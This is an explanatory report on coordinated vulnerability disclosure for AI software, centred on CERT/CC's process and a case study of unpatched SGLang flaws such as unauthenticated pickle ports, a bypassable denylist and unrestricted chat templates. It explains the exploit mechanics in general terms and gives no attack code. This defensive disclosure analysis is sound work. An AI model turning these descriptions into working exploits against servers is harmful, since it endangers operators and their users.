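# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI tools: how CERT/CC coordination, CVE issuance and maintainer mitigations work in practice

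## How a flaw in an AI tool is reported, coordinated and published

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it and agreeing with them on when to make it public. It works for AI tools much as it does for browsers and routers. AI tools here are the libraries that load AI models, the servers that run models and return their answers, and the agents that let a model operate other programs. A flaw in any of these tools can let an outsider read private data or take over the machine it runs on.

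Making a flaw public before a remedy exists helps attackers, but keeping it private leaves users at risk without their knowing it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosure to limit both risks since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its staff describe coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as a process for reducing the attacker's advantage while a flaw is being repaired. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* acknowledges that no formula minimizes the harm, short of not writing the flaw in the first place.

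### Who takes part

The finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it. Finders may be salaried researchers, students or hobbyists. They generally want a fix, public credit and some assurance that nobody will sue them. Some finders also hope for a bounty.

The maintainer controls the affected code. CERT/CC's documents call the maintainer the vendor, even when it is one volunteer. Maintainers want reports they can reproduce and time to write and test a fix. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) describes what Valsorda used to teach new members of the Go programming language's security team, which he led. He taught that open-source maintainers may ignore an ordinary bug report, because it asks for free work. A finder who reports a vulnerability, however, tells the maintainer about the flaw and keeps it secret so that a fix can reach users before an exploit does.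 In return, the maintainer owes the finder a quick answer, progress updates and credit.

The projects that build on the maintainer's code and the organisations that run it need to know which versions have the flaw and what to do about it. Most of them learn of it only at the same time as everyone else, including attackers.

A coordinator is a third party who connects the finder and the maintainer. According to CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator*, finders bring one in when they are new to the process, lack the time to see a case through, or cannot agree with the maintainer. They may disagree about whether the behaviour is a security problem, how much detail to publish, or when to publish it.

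Another reason to involve a coordinator is that a flaw can affect many vendors. When the flaw is in a library, one project fixes it and everyone who bundles the library must then update. CERT/CC calls this a vertical supply chain. When the flaw is in a protocol, many vendors may each have to fix their own products, and the supply chain is horizontal. Both kinds occur in AI. A model server bundles other projects' libraries, and competing servers can contain the same mistake.

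### One report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher finds that an open-source model server will run code contained in messages sent to one of its network ports. The researcher first looks for a private way to report the flaw, such as an address in a security.txt file on the project's website or GitHub's private reporting form. The form opens a draft GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) that only the maintainers and the researcher can see. A good report gives the affected version, the likely harm and a proof of concept (just enough code to show that the flaw is real).

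The maintainer then acknowledges the report. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) suggests doing so within two to three business days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guide with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. The agencies advise maintainers to keep vulnerability reports out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook them or leak them by accident. They also note that expectations differ for open-source maintainers, an exception that covers many AI tools.

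The maintainer then tries to reproduce the flaw and decides how serious it is. If the maintainer confirms the flaw, they and the reporter agree on an embargo, a period when both keep the flaw private while the maintainer prepares a fix.

Unlike plain secrecy, an embargo has an end date and a known group of people who share the information. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises projects to list those people in advance and set up a private place to develop patches. The flaw's existence need not be secret. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began a trial of naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting each flaw, while withholding the details.

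Embargoes also become less effective over time. Attackers may find the flaw on their own, as CISA points out, and each additional participant might leak it. CERT/CC therefore advises finders and vendors to consider a shorter embargo when a case involves many parties. This advice is hard to follow because such cases also tend to take longer to resolve. Valsorda now doubts that embargoes help much, because attackers can find the same flaws with AI models, while Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, maintains that the speed of AI does not override the need for a process run by people and based on trust.

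During the embargo, the maintainer writes the patch and, if following CISA's advice, sends it to the finder to check. This check takes little effort because the finder already has the proof of concept and knows where the weakness is. CISA also wants developers to search the rest of their code for the same kind of mistake. In the example, that would mean checking every other port on which the server accepts messages.

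Before publication, the flaw needs an identifier that everyone can use. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue, gives each entry an identifier, the CVE ID, and a description, the CVE record. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) may assign these IDs, each within a stated scope, and many software companies are CNAs for their own products. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 using factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether they need a password. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, republishes CVE records and adds scores and product data to some of them.

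On the agreed day the maintainer releases the patched version with an advisory, and the finder often publishes a separate account. CISA's guide lists what the advisory should contain:

- a description of the flaw and its root cause
- the affected products and versions
- a severity score and the CVE ID
- any known exploitation
- the remediations and, as a separate item, the mitigations
- credit to the finder, if the finder agrees

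Some maintainers skip this step and ship a silent fix, which repairs the flaw without mentioning it. CISA discourages this because users have less reason to install an update if they don't know it fixes a vulnerability.

CERT/CC often revises its advisories after publishing them. In early November 2026, nine of the fifteen newest entries in its *Vulnerability Notes Database* had a revision date later than their publication date, by two weeks at most. One of the nine, a 26 October note on the cryptographic library mpc-lib, has a title that begins "Retraction of". A user who reads an advisory only on the day it appears may miss later corrections.

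### CERT/CC's 45 days

In the simplest cases, the finder and maintainer handle all this themselves. When they cannot, CERT/CC gets involved and sets a deadline for disclosure. On 3 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, that from 9 October it would publish all vulnerabilities reported to it 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would continue to withhold exploits, the working code that shows how to use a flaw.

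CERT/CC's 45-day rule has barely changed in 26 years. The opening of its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* repeats the old sentence almost word for word but drops the initial "All", and further down CERT/CC reserves the right not to publish every report. CERT/CC considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization to meet" and says a shorter one would not realistically help. It also argues against waiting indefinitely, because without responsible publication, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act.

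CERT/CC is likely to shorten the period if it has evidence that attackers are using the flaw, or if the threat is especially serious. It extends the period when the fix requires a difficult change, such as one to a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Vendors can also negotiate another date.

CERT/CC's documents differ slightly on when the clock starts. Under the policy it starts with the initial report, but in the step-by-step description of a case it starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor. The two dates should be close, since CERT/CC forwards reports as soon as practical, but a finder scheduling a conference talk would be wise to ask which date applies.

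During the embargo, CERT/CC shares reports with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, which may be more people than many finders expect. They can include vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected, outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure, and CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC.

CERT/CC cannot force a maintainer to fix a flaw, but it can publish an advisory. If a maintainer never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn downstream vendors, sends a reminder and then publishes anyway. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after one or two flaws have been published without their involvement. A finder who submits a report accepts that CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its own website, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

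Other finders usually set a 90-day deadline, largely following the example of Google's Project Zero. Under the rules Project Zero adopted in 2021, a vendor has 90 days to produce a patch. Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, or on day 90 if there is no patch. The deadline is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

CERT/CC's 45-day period is half as long as Project Zero's 90 days, but the gap is smaller in practice. Project Zero counts from its first message to the vendor. CERT/CC usually recommends that finders contact the maintainer themselves first, and it treats about two weeks without a reply as a reason to step in. A finder who does this will see publication roughly 60 days after the first e-mail, about a month earlier than under Project Zero's deadline. That month matters for a large company with long test cycles. Many open-source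 AI projects release a new version every few weeks, so 45 days is normally enough for them to ship a patch if someone reads the report.

### Which reports CERT/CC accepts

CERT/CC turns many reports away. Besides the two-week silence, an older CERT/CC FAQ lists several conditions that count in favour of a case: a critical fix that the vendor never properly documented, a flaw that affects several vendors, possible national or worldwide damage, a dispute that needs a mediator, and a finder who wishes to remain anonymous. CERT/CC's *Report a Vulnerability* also gives priority to sectors that are new to vulnerability disclosure, a description that fits AI well.

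Other criteria make CERT/CC less likely to accept reports on AI tools. It scores each new report with the "environmental" part of CVSS, which adjusts a flaw's severity to the setting where the software is used, and it often declines reports on software with few users. A young AI project can have few users when a flaw is reported and be running in many companies a year later. CERT/CC also gives low priority to reports without a proof of concept or a proposed patch. It generally declines requests for only a CVE ID, or for publicity after the finder and vendor have done most of the coordination.

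When CERT/CC declines a report, it advises the finder to keep trying to reach the maintainer, and says the finder may then consider publishing independently. It asks finders who publish to give enough detail for users to understand and block the attack, but not a full proof of concept.

### VINCE and the vulnerability note

CERT/CC runs its cases in an online system called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Someone who finds a flaw fills in a form and receives a tracking number. The report stays "pending" while the coordinators ask questions and decide whether to accept it. If they do, the status changes to "open" and the case gets a second number beginning with VU# (CERT/CC, *For Reporters*).

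The coordinators then invite the affected maintainers into a shared discussion. Everyone in the case can read the finder's original report and all posts, including those written before they joined, so a finder should write the first report with every future participant in mind. The shared discussion also means the coordinator doesn't have to relay messages between parties when many vendors are involved. Private messages in VINCE go only to and from CERT/CC, so a finder and a maintainer cannot talk privately with each other there.

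CERT/CC asks each maintainer whether the flaw is real, whether a recent or upcoming release already addresses it, when a fix will be ready if not, and what further information would help. The maintainer also sets a status for its product, which CERT/CC's *Case Handling* lists as "Affected", "Unaffected" or "Unknown", and may add a statement. CERT/CC typically circulates a draft of its advisory for comment one to two weeks before the planned publication date. It assigns a CVE ID itself if necessary, mainly when no affected vendor is a CNA or when the vendor's CNA declines.

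CERT/CC publishes the finished advisory as a vulnerability note. *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (CERT/CC, 16 November 2026) illustrates the format, although it does not concern AI. It begins with the release and revision dates, followed by a short overview of what an attacker could do, in this case overwrite protected files. A longer description explains that the flaw arises because several programs compare file names byte by byte, while Apple's file system treats some different spellings as the same name. Notes normally continue with the impact, the available solutions, credit to the finder, a list of vendors with their status, and the CVE IDs.

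CERT/CC includes vendor statements verbatim in its vulnerability notes, even if they arrive after publication or dispute its assessment. Readers of a contested note can therefore often see both positions. If the maintainer never took part, the note contains only the finder's and CERT/CC's account.

### AI tools as a special setting

The Software Engineering Institute set up a separate AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in November 2023. The institute's researchers had concluded that summer that the need was urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team is meant to respond to threats and incidents that arise from AI and to lead research on reducing vulnerabilities in AI systems, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response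 Team*.

AISIRT works on reports alongside CERT/CC. Since July 2026, some of these reports may come through FLARE-AI, an open-source website where anyone can describe an AI flaw in a standard form and send it to several recipients, including VINCE. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that this is needed because a finder typically notices a problem in one product and tells one vendor, and nobody checks whether other products share the weakness.

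Many such weaknesses come from how AI software stores and moves its data. A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers save to a file and share. Most AI work is done in Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects. For years, the standard model files of PyTorch, the most widely used AI library, relied on pickle.

A pickle file holds a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order as it loads the file. Some instructions call a function that the file names, using arguments that the file also supplies. In an ordinary file, that function might arrange a block of numbers into a matrix. But the format doesn't limit which function a file can name, so an attacker can choose one that starts a program on the computer loading the file. The function runs during loading, so inspecting the object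 afterwards is too late to stop it.

Python's documentation has long warned users to unpickle only data they trust. That rule was tolerable when programs mostly read files they had written themselves, but it became a poor one once people began downloading models from strangers on public sites such as Hugging Face, the largest host of shared models.

Model authors can also include code openly. If a model has an unusual design that the standard library does not support, its author can put Python files next to the weights. Hugging Face's libraries have a setting, trust_remote_code, that lets the user decide whether that code may run. Because the code is meant to run, the user's safety depends on whether the library enforces that choice in every code path that can load a model.

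Internal messages are a less visible route of attack. A large model often runs as several processes spread over several machines, and these processes constantly exchange Python objects, for which pickle is a convenient format. If the receiving port is open to the network and requires no password, anyone who can reach it can send a malicious pickle that runs code on the server. Several of the flaws reported in the model server SGLang are of this kind.

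Much of this software leaves ports open because researchers wrote it for their own clusters, where everyone on the network was a colleague and passwords were inconvenient. Companies now run the same programs in production, sometimes on cloud machines reachable from the internet. A maintainer may answer a report by pointing to documentation that tells users to keep the port private, and the finder will reply that many users do not. They agree on how the program behaves but disagree on whether that behavior is a vulnerability, which is harder for a coordinator to settle than a question of fact.

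### Fixes and mitigations

A fix changes the code to remove the cause of a vulnerability, while a mitigation reduces the risk without necessarily removing the cause. For example, a project that replaces pickle with Hugging Face's safetensors format has fixed the problem, because safetensors files hold only numbers and a plain description of their layout, with no instructions to carry out. A project that keeps pickle can mitigate the problem by letting files call only approved functions, or by making its server accept connections only from programs on the same machine by default.

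Maintainers often have good reasons to choose a mitigation, which can be ready in days and need not break the many models already saved in the old format. PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, took a middle course by making restricted loading the default and keeping unrestricted loading as an opt-in. CISA also accepts configuration changes and additional security controls as possible remedies.

A mitigation covers only the attack routes its author thought of, and protects only the users who leave it switched on. An attacker could bypass it through a second loading function that ignores the setting, or by using an approved function to call one that is not approved. CISA warns suppliers not to assume, when they judge the severity of a flaw, that customers have applied existing mitigations or hardening advice.

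A CVE record may not show whether a release fixes a flaw or only mitigates it. The record lists the affected versions, and a release that contains only a mitigation may appear there as the first safe one. Vulnerability scanners compare installed software against such lists, so they will report an upgraded machine as safe even if an administrator has turned off the new setting that provides the mitigation.

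## SGLang: five advisories for a project that did not answer CERT/CC

SGLang is open-source software for serving language models and models that generate images and video. LMSYS, the organisation behind it, released the first version in January 2024. By December 2026, SGLang was running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026).

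Between March and July 2026, CERT/CC published five vulnerability notes on SGLang, covering fourteen CVE IDs. The maintainers did not respond in the first four cases, and CERT/CC said its attempts to coordinate in the fifth were unsuccessful. But the project fixed some of the flaws in public over the same months.

### The first case, February to April 2026

Igor Stepansky of Orca Security, a cloud security company, found the first two flaws on 4 February 2026 while auditing model servers. The same day, he reported them to SGLang through GitHub's private form and to CERT/CC, without waiting the usual two weeks for the maintainers to reply.

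CERT/CC opened case VU#665416 on 9 February and invited the maintainers to join it. The next day it confirmed that it would publish on 26 March, 45 days after opening the case and 50 days after Orca's report. So here CERT/CC counted its usual 45 days from its own first contact with the maintainers.

The maintainers did not accept the invitation. CERT/CC wrote to them directly on 17 February and again got no answer. On 23 February the two flaws received the identifiers CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, and CERT/CC said it planned to ask CISA for help.

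CERT/CC then did work that maintainers normally do. Christopher Cullen, the CERT/CC researcher on the case, had a patch ready by 2 March. CERT/CC sent it to the project the next day in a second private GitHub advisory, which the maintainers also did not answer. Cullen also found a third flaw, which was assigned CVE-2026-3989 on 11 March.

CERT/CC published its note on 12 March, two weeks ahead of schedule and with no official patch available. Neither CERT/CC nor Orca has explained the early date. The most likely reason is that Orca published first. Antiproof, another finder, dates Orca's post to 11 March, which is also the last date in Orca's own timeline. CERT/CC lets finders publish whenever they like, and it had little left to keep private once the post was online. Orca and CERT/CC may also have agreed to stop waiting for a project that had not answered them for five weeks. Active attacks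 would have been another reason to publish early, but Orca knew of none.

Antiproof independently found one of Orca's two flaws and reported it to SGLang's maintainers, along with three others, on 10 March, a day before Orca's post appeared. A second discovery is a good argument for ending an embargo, because it suggests that attackers could find the flaw too. But there is no sign that Orca or CERT/CC knew about it in time, and CERT/CC did not notify SGLang of Antiproof's other findings until 2 April. On 10 March the maintainers were probably the only people who had both reports, and they were not talking to either finder.

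The response was faster after CERT/CC published its note. A week later, on 19 March, zwang86 (2026) opened a pull request (a proposed code change) on SGLang's public GitHub page, titled *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*. A maintainer merged it on 27 March. The pull request begins by describing all three CVEs, but its title mentions only the third. A separate pull request, number 21435, dealt with the two flaws that Orca had found. Both changes went into version 0.5.10, and on 7 April CERT/CC revised its note to say that this version addressed the vulnerabilities.

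The two pull requests are easy to confuse. GitLab's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), an entry in a database that security scanners use, cites zwang86's pull request, number 20904, for a flaw that 21435 addressed. The error doesn't harm anyone who upgrades to 0.5.10, which includes both changes. But a company that maintains its own copy of SGLang and applies fixes individually could rely on the reference, apply only 20904, and leave the network port open.

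### What CERT/CC's patch would have closed

All three flaws come from loading pickle data, which can contain code that runs on loading, from untrusted sources. CVE-2026-3059 affects servers that generate images or video. On startup, these servers also launch a background process called a broker, which accepts jobs on a second network port, by default the main port number plus one. The broker listened on all of the machine's network interfaces, required no password, and unpickled each message as soon as it arrived. SGLang had error handling around this step, but an attacker's code would already have run before it could catch an error.

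SGLang even had a setting, broker_host, for choosing where the broker should listen. The code ignored it.

CVE-2026-3060 is the same mistake in a different module. That module lets a separate process, possibly on another machine, encode images and similar input before the language model uses them. Orca points out that different people maintain the two modules, so one might be fixed without the other. CVE-2026-3989 is in a debugging script that reloads saved crash data. An attacker would have to plant a file and wait for an operator to open it, so Orca rates this flaw 7.8 out of 10 and the other two 9.8. The higher scores apply only to servers that use the vulnerable features, and an ordinary text-only SGLang server has neither switched on.

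Cullen's patch made the broker listen only on localhost by default, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Orca judged that this would end remote attacks on the broker, and that is right for anyone who keeps the default. But the patch also made the broker_host setting work, so an operator could still choose an address that other machines can reach.

The second change replaced pickle with msgpack, a format that holds plain data and no executable instructions. To keep older parts of SGLang working, the patch tried to read each message as msgpack and, if that failed, read it as pickle. This gives little protection, because an attacker can send a malicious pickle message, which fails to parse as msgpack and so reaches the old, unsafe code. Orca accepted the fallback as a temporary measure provided the broker stayed on localhost, and warned that msgpack alone would not stop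 a remote attack.

The patch therefore mitigated the problem without fixing it. Orca counted more than 20 places where SGLang loads pickle data, and argued that only the project itself could take on replacing them all.

SGLang's own repair in 0.5.10 was similar. The project bound the ports to localhost for the two network flaws. In its revised note, CERT/CC does not distinguish this from a fix and says only that the version "addresses the vulnerabilities".

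Orca's review of the patch also shows how hard it is to judge which ports are safe. Orca noticed that another part of the same module still used pickle to communicate with the scheduler, the process that hands out work to the model. Orca gave this lower priority because the scheduler's port was internal, but Antiproof had found that many installations expose that port. SGLang's code keeps the scheduler on localhost by default, but every serving example in the project's installation guide opens the server to all networks, and the scheduler follows that setting. Merging CERT/CC's patch would have left this route open.

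### Four more notes

The second note, VU#915947, came out on 20 April and concerned a different kind of flaw. Many model files include a chat template, a short text that specifies how the server should arrange a conversation before passing it to the model. SGLang processed these templates with Jinja2, a Python tool whose templates can contain expressions as well as text. Jinja2 has a restricted mode for untrusted templates, but SGLang did not use it for reranking, in which a model sorts documents by how well they match a query.

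Stuart Beck, who reported the flaw, showed that an attacker could publish a model with a malicious template and wait for someone to download it. The attacker's code would run when a reranking request arrived, even one from an ordinary user. CERT/CC assigned the flaw CVE-2026-5760 and recommended switching to Jinja2's restricted mode. The change is small for a maintainer, but an operator who does not edit source code can do little except avoid models from unknown authors. A firewall does not help much, because the operator downloads the malicious file.

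The project eventually merged a community member's fix, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*. Tenable's *CVE-2026-5760* lists pull request 23660 as a reference, which is probably that fix. In its note, last revised on 27 April, CERT/CC says it obtained no response or patch during coordination and does not mention the community fix.

CERT/CC published the remaining three flaws that Antiproof reported on 18 May, in VU#777338. It had notified SGLang on 2 April, and the 45-day period ended on a Sunday, so it published the next day. Antiproof had first written to the maintainers on 10 March, 69 days before publication.

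The first of the three, CVE-2026-7301, involves the scheduler port that Orca had considered internal. CVE-2026-7302 lets an outsider write files anywhere the server has permission to write, because SGLang used the file names that came with uploaded images without checking them. CVE-2026-7304 affects an option that lets users send their own code to adjust how the model picks its next word. SGLang unpacked that code with dill, a library similar to pickle that has the same weakness.

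The two published accounts disagree on who is at risk. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) states that all three flaws require the image and video features. Antiproof lists only the custom-code option and a reachable server as conditions for CVE-2026-7304. SGLang's documentation recommended that option for two popular text models, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. Someone running DeepSeek-R1 as documented could have concluded from CERT/CC's overview that the note did not apply to them. CERT/CC also says that the scheduler accepts outside connections by default, whereas Antiproof traces this to the installation guide. A maintainer who read the draft could have corrected both points quickly.

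OSV's *PYSEC-2026-536* (2026), a June entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, repeats the error about the default. It also gives a last affected version where a fixed version would normally go. Scanners that use this format treat anything newer as safe, which is risky because SGLang's maintainers have confirmed nothing about the flaw.

On 16 July CERT/CC published VU#326070 about CVE-2026-14890, which concerns another port that accepted pickle messages without a password. The port belongs to a backup system for "expert-parallel" models, which spread their parts over many processors. This system must be switched on, and it listens on an outside address because it serves other machines. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) again records no response from the maintainers, but also reports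 that they had begun to replace pickle with msgpack.

The fifth note, VU#281278, followed two weeks later with six CVEs that Apoorv Dayal reported. CERT/CC describes three ways to run code on a server, a way to read local files and reach internal services through an image address in a request, a leak of API keys, and a way to copy a model's weights from a server with no API keys set. The table below lists all five notes.

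| Note and date (2026) | CVE IDs | Root cause | Maintainer response | Fix status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VU#665416, 12 March | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060, CVE-2026-3989 | Pickle data from open network ports and from crash files | None to CERT/CC; public code changes after publication | Version 0.5.10 moves the ports to localhost and filters the crash files |
| VU#915947, 20 April | CVE-2026-5760 | Chat templates run without restrictions | None to CERT/CC | None at publication; project later merged a community fix |
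| VU#777338, 18 May | CVE-2026-7301, CVE-2026-7302, CVE-2026-7304 | Pickle and dill data from the network; unchecked names of uploaded files | None to CERT/CC | None at publication |
| VU#326070, 16 July | CVE-2026-14890 | Pickle data from an open network port | None to CERT/CC; public move to msgpack under way | None at publication; a setting reduces the risk |
| VU#281278, 30 July | Six, all beginning CVE-2026-: 15969, 15971, 15974, 15976, 15977 and 15978 | Incomplete pickle filter, escape from a restricted debugging tool, unchecked image addresses, unsafe loading of weights, exposed keys, open weight-transfer routes | Coordination unsuccessful; public move to msgpack under way | None at publication |

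### What the denylist and the default setting left open

Two of the project's own protections appear in the July notes, and both left gaps.

The first is SafeUnpickler, a filter that SGLang puts in front of pickle. It uses a denylist, which blocks functions the maintainers have listed as dangerous and allows everything else. A working AI server has thousands of functions available, from Python and every installed package, and an attacker needs only one useful function that the maintainers didn't list. Dayal found a way past the list through a route for loading LoRA adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. This flaw became CVE-2026-15969. An allowlist, which permits only named functions, would fail more safely, because an omission would stop a legitimate file from working and someone would report it.

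Version 0.5.10 also used SafeUnpickler to address CVE-2026-3989, the flaw in the debugging script. CERT/CC describes the bypass only for the adapter route. But if the script relies on the same list, a malicious crash file could probably get through too, and version 0.5.10 would protect against that flaw less well than CERT/CC's March note suggests.

The second protection is a setting, SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC, that controls whether SGLang's processes exchange pickle messages. By July an operator could set it to "false", and CERT/CC recommended doing so in both July notes. The default was still "true", so SGLang used the unsafe format unless an operator changed the setting, even though the project had already built much of the alternative.

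The maintainers may have had a practical reason for not making msgpack the default. Some parts of SGLang may still send objects that msgpack cannot represent, and an upgrade that breaks the server annoys every user, even those who would never have been attacked through an open port. PyTorch, by contrast, had made restricted loading its default. SGLang's choice protected only the few operators who read CERT/CC's notes. CERT/CC also told them to edit one of SGLang's source files, and reinstalling or upgrading the software could undo the edit without warning.

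Most of the flaws Dayal reported would remain even if the setting were changed. Its name suggests that it covers messages between SGLang's own processes, but several of the July flaws arrive through ordinary web requests or model files. For example, CVE-2026-15976 arises when SGLang loads new weights from a Hugging Face repository and falls back to PyTorch's unrestricted loading. The fallback in CERT/CC's March patch has the same design, in which the safe method protects only people who choose to use it.

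### Silent in one channel, active in another

CERT/CC has no statement from SGLang in any of the five cases, so the project's reasons for not responding can only be inferred. The project was active, however. It merged fixes for the first case within about two weeks of publication, accepted a community fix for the April flaw, and began a large rewrite of how its processes communicate.

The maintainers changed the ports themselves once the flaws were public, so it is unlikely that they left CERT/CC unanswered because they regarded open ports as the operator's problem.

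Limited attention is a more plausible explanation. LMSYS acknowledges that it put development speed ahead of stable interfaces for most of SGLang's life, and it shipped more than 150 releases in under three years. Handling a report through a coordination system means joining an unfamiliar platform, confirming a flaw, agreeing on a date and writing a statement, which is more work than reviewing and merging a public pull request. But CERT/CC also supplied a finished patch, and nobody took it up, while zwang86's was merged eight days after it appeared. The obvious difference is that CERT/CC's patch was in a private advisory, while zwang86's was where the developers work every day and had a published CVE attached.

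Access may have played a part too, because only some of a project's members can see its private advisories on GitHub. In a project with separate teams for separate modules, the engineer who was replacing pickle may never have seen the reports about it. This would explain how CERT/CC could report no contact with the project and praise its progress in the same note.

SGLang did work with at least one outside company on a security problem that autumn. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes how a configuration mistake at Cloudflare triggered a bug in SGLang that exposed parts of the KV cache, the stored intermediate results of a conversation, across requests. Cloudflare presents the repair as joint work "with SGLang". Cloudflare runs the software at scale and a few weeks later joined LMSYS in founding the SGLang Consortium. An independent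 researcher with a GitHub account has no comparable way to get the maintainers' attention.

Maintainers' silence also changes how later finders report flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a remote attacker crash part of SGLang. Its references include a public GitHub issue. The exploit was already public, and in July the maintainers had still not accepted the proposed fix. Opening a public issue at least reaches the developers, but it gives attackers the same information on the same day.

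### October's CVEs, a breach and version 1.0

More CVE IDs followed in the autumn from outside CERT/CC. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) reproduces a record published on 16 October by VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE IDs. The flaw, which scores 9.2, is in the dumper, an optional debugging tool. If an operator has opened the tool's port, an outsider can send it a filter expression that escapes its restrictions and runs code.

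CERT/CC's July note had already described an escape from the dumper's restrictions as CVE-2026-15971. The two descriptions are so similar that they may refer to one flaw with two identifiers. Either way, VulnCheck lists versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 as affected, so the dumper was still unsafe well after CERT/CC's warning. That range begins with the release that CERT/CC recommends for the first three flaws. Operators who upgraded in April to fix one flaw therefore received a dumper with another, although they would have had to switch the dumper on to be exposed. A second October record describes a way to crash or block servers running versions up to 0.5.19. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026) rates this flaw as high severity.

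On 9 November NEAR AI, a company that sells access to AI models, announced that an intruder had used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of its servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder moved from that server to other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents, and two customers' API keys were visible in logs.

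NEAR AI had promised some customers extra privacy through a confidential mode, which processes requests inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware designed to keep data private even from the company that runs the machine. SGLang runs inside that environment, so an attacker who controls SGLang can see the requests it handles. NEAR AI acknowledged that the intruder could have watched requests on the server on 8 November, including confidential ones.

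Nobody has said publicly which flaw the intruder used. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted the day after the announcement that NEAR AI had not given a CVE number or the affected versions, or said whether SGLang had released a fix. NEAR AI said it had reported the vulnerability to the project and installed a fix on all its own servers. Companies are more likely to report a flaw they believe is new or at least unpatched, so the report is a weak sign that this one was. But it could have been either one of the unpatched flaws in CERT/CC's notes or a completely unknown one, so we can't tell from the breach whether publishing those notes helped attackers.

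CERT/CC's standard advice is to keep SGLang's interfaces away from untrusted networks. This doesn't fully protect a company that serves customers, because it can hide its internal ports from them but has to accept their requests. An attacker can still exploit flaws that a normal request can trigger, such as the one involving image addresses, unless the company filters requests before they reach SGLang.

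LMSYS released SGLang 1.0.0 on 4 December and now promises predictable upgrades. It will also treat it as a bug if SGLang ignores a setting the user has chosen, as the old code did with `broker_host`.

Park's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a Korean guide to the release, reports that administrative routes, including those that load adapters and update weights, now require a key. This should stop strangers from using two of the routes in CERT/CC's last note, though it does not make the loading code behind them safer. The change also makes another of the July flaws, CVE-2026-15977, more relevant, because it leaks credentials on servers where the administrator's key is the only one configured. Operators who set only that key to satisfy the new rule need to know whether the project has fixed the leak.

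Park also found that two security changes were missing from the 1.0.0 release. One adds API keys to the server for image and video models. The other stops SGLang from fetching media from private network addresses, which appears aimed at the problem with image addresses that Dayal reported. The project's tracking page presented both as part of 1.0, but at release they existed only in the development version.

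### Publishing without a fix

As with SGLang, flaws in LMCache (CVE-2026-105192) and ChromaDB (CVE-2026-45829) became public before a fix was available. LMCache stores and reuses intermediate results for model servers, and ChromaDB is a database that AI applications use to find relevant text.

Publishing flaws without a fix helps attackers, and the SGLang flaws are easy to exploit. Orca warned that turning its findings into a working attack would take minimal effort, and CERT/CC's notes name the vulnerable components and, in some cases, the exact function.

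However, secrecy was not protecting users very well. Antiproof found the broker flaw without an advisory, five weeks after Orca did. The underlying mistake is well known, and anyone can search SGLang's public code for the places where it loads pickle data. Attackers are also looking for flaws on their own. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images, and took full control of a university's server. No patched release existed at the time.

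Operators could also protect themselves against many of the SGLang flaws without a patch by blocking a port or switching off a feature they did not need, but only if someone told them which one. This applies most to the open ports in the March, May and July notes, and less to April's malicious templates, where the useful advice was addressed to the developers.

Publication also put pressure on the project, with mixed results. In the first case, a public note led to a proposed fix within seven days, after five weeks of private messages had no visible effect. The later notes had less effect. The dumper was still vulnerable in October, and the block on private addresses was left out of a major release four months after CERT/CC's note.

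On balance, CERT/CC was right to publish. In the first case, there was no sign that anyone at SGLang was using the embargo to prepare a fix, so the two weeks that users lost in March probably did them little harm. Orca's decision to print the core of its proof of concept is harder to defend. Operators needed to know which port to close, but they could have closed it without seeing attack code.

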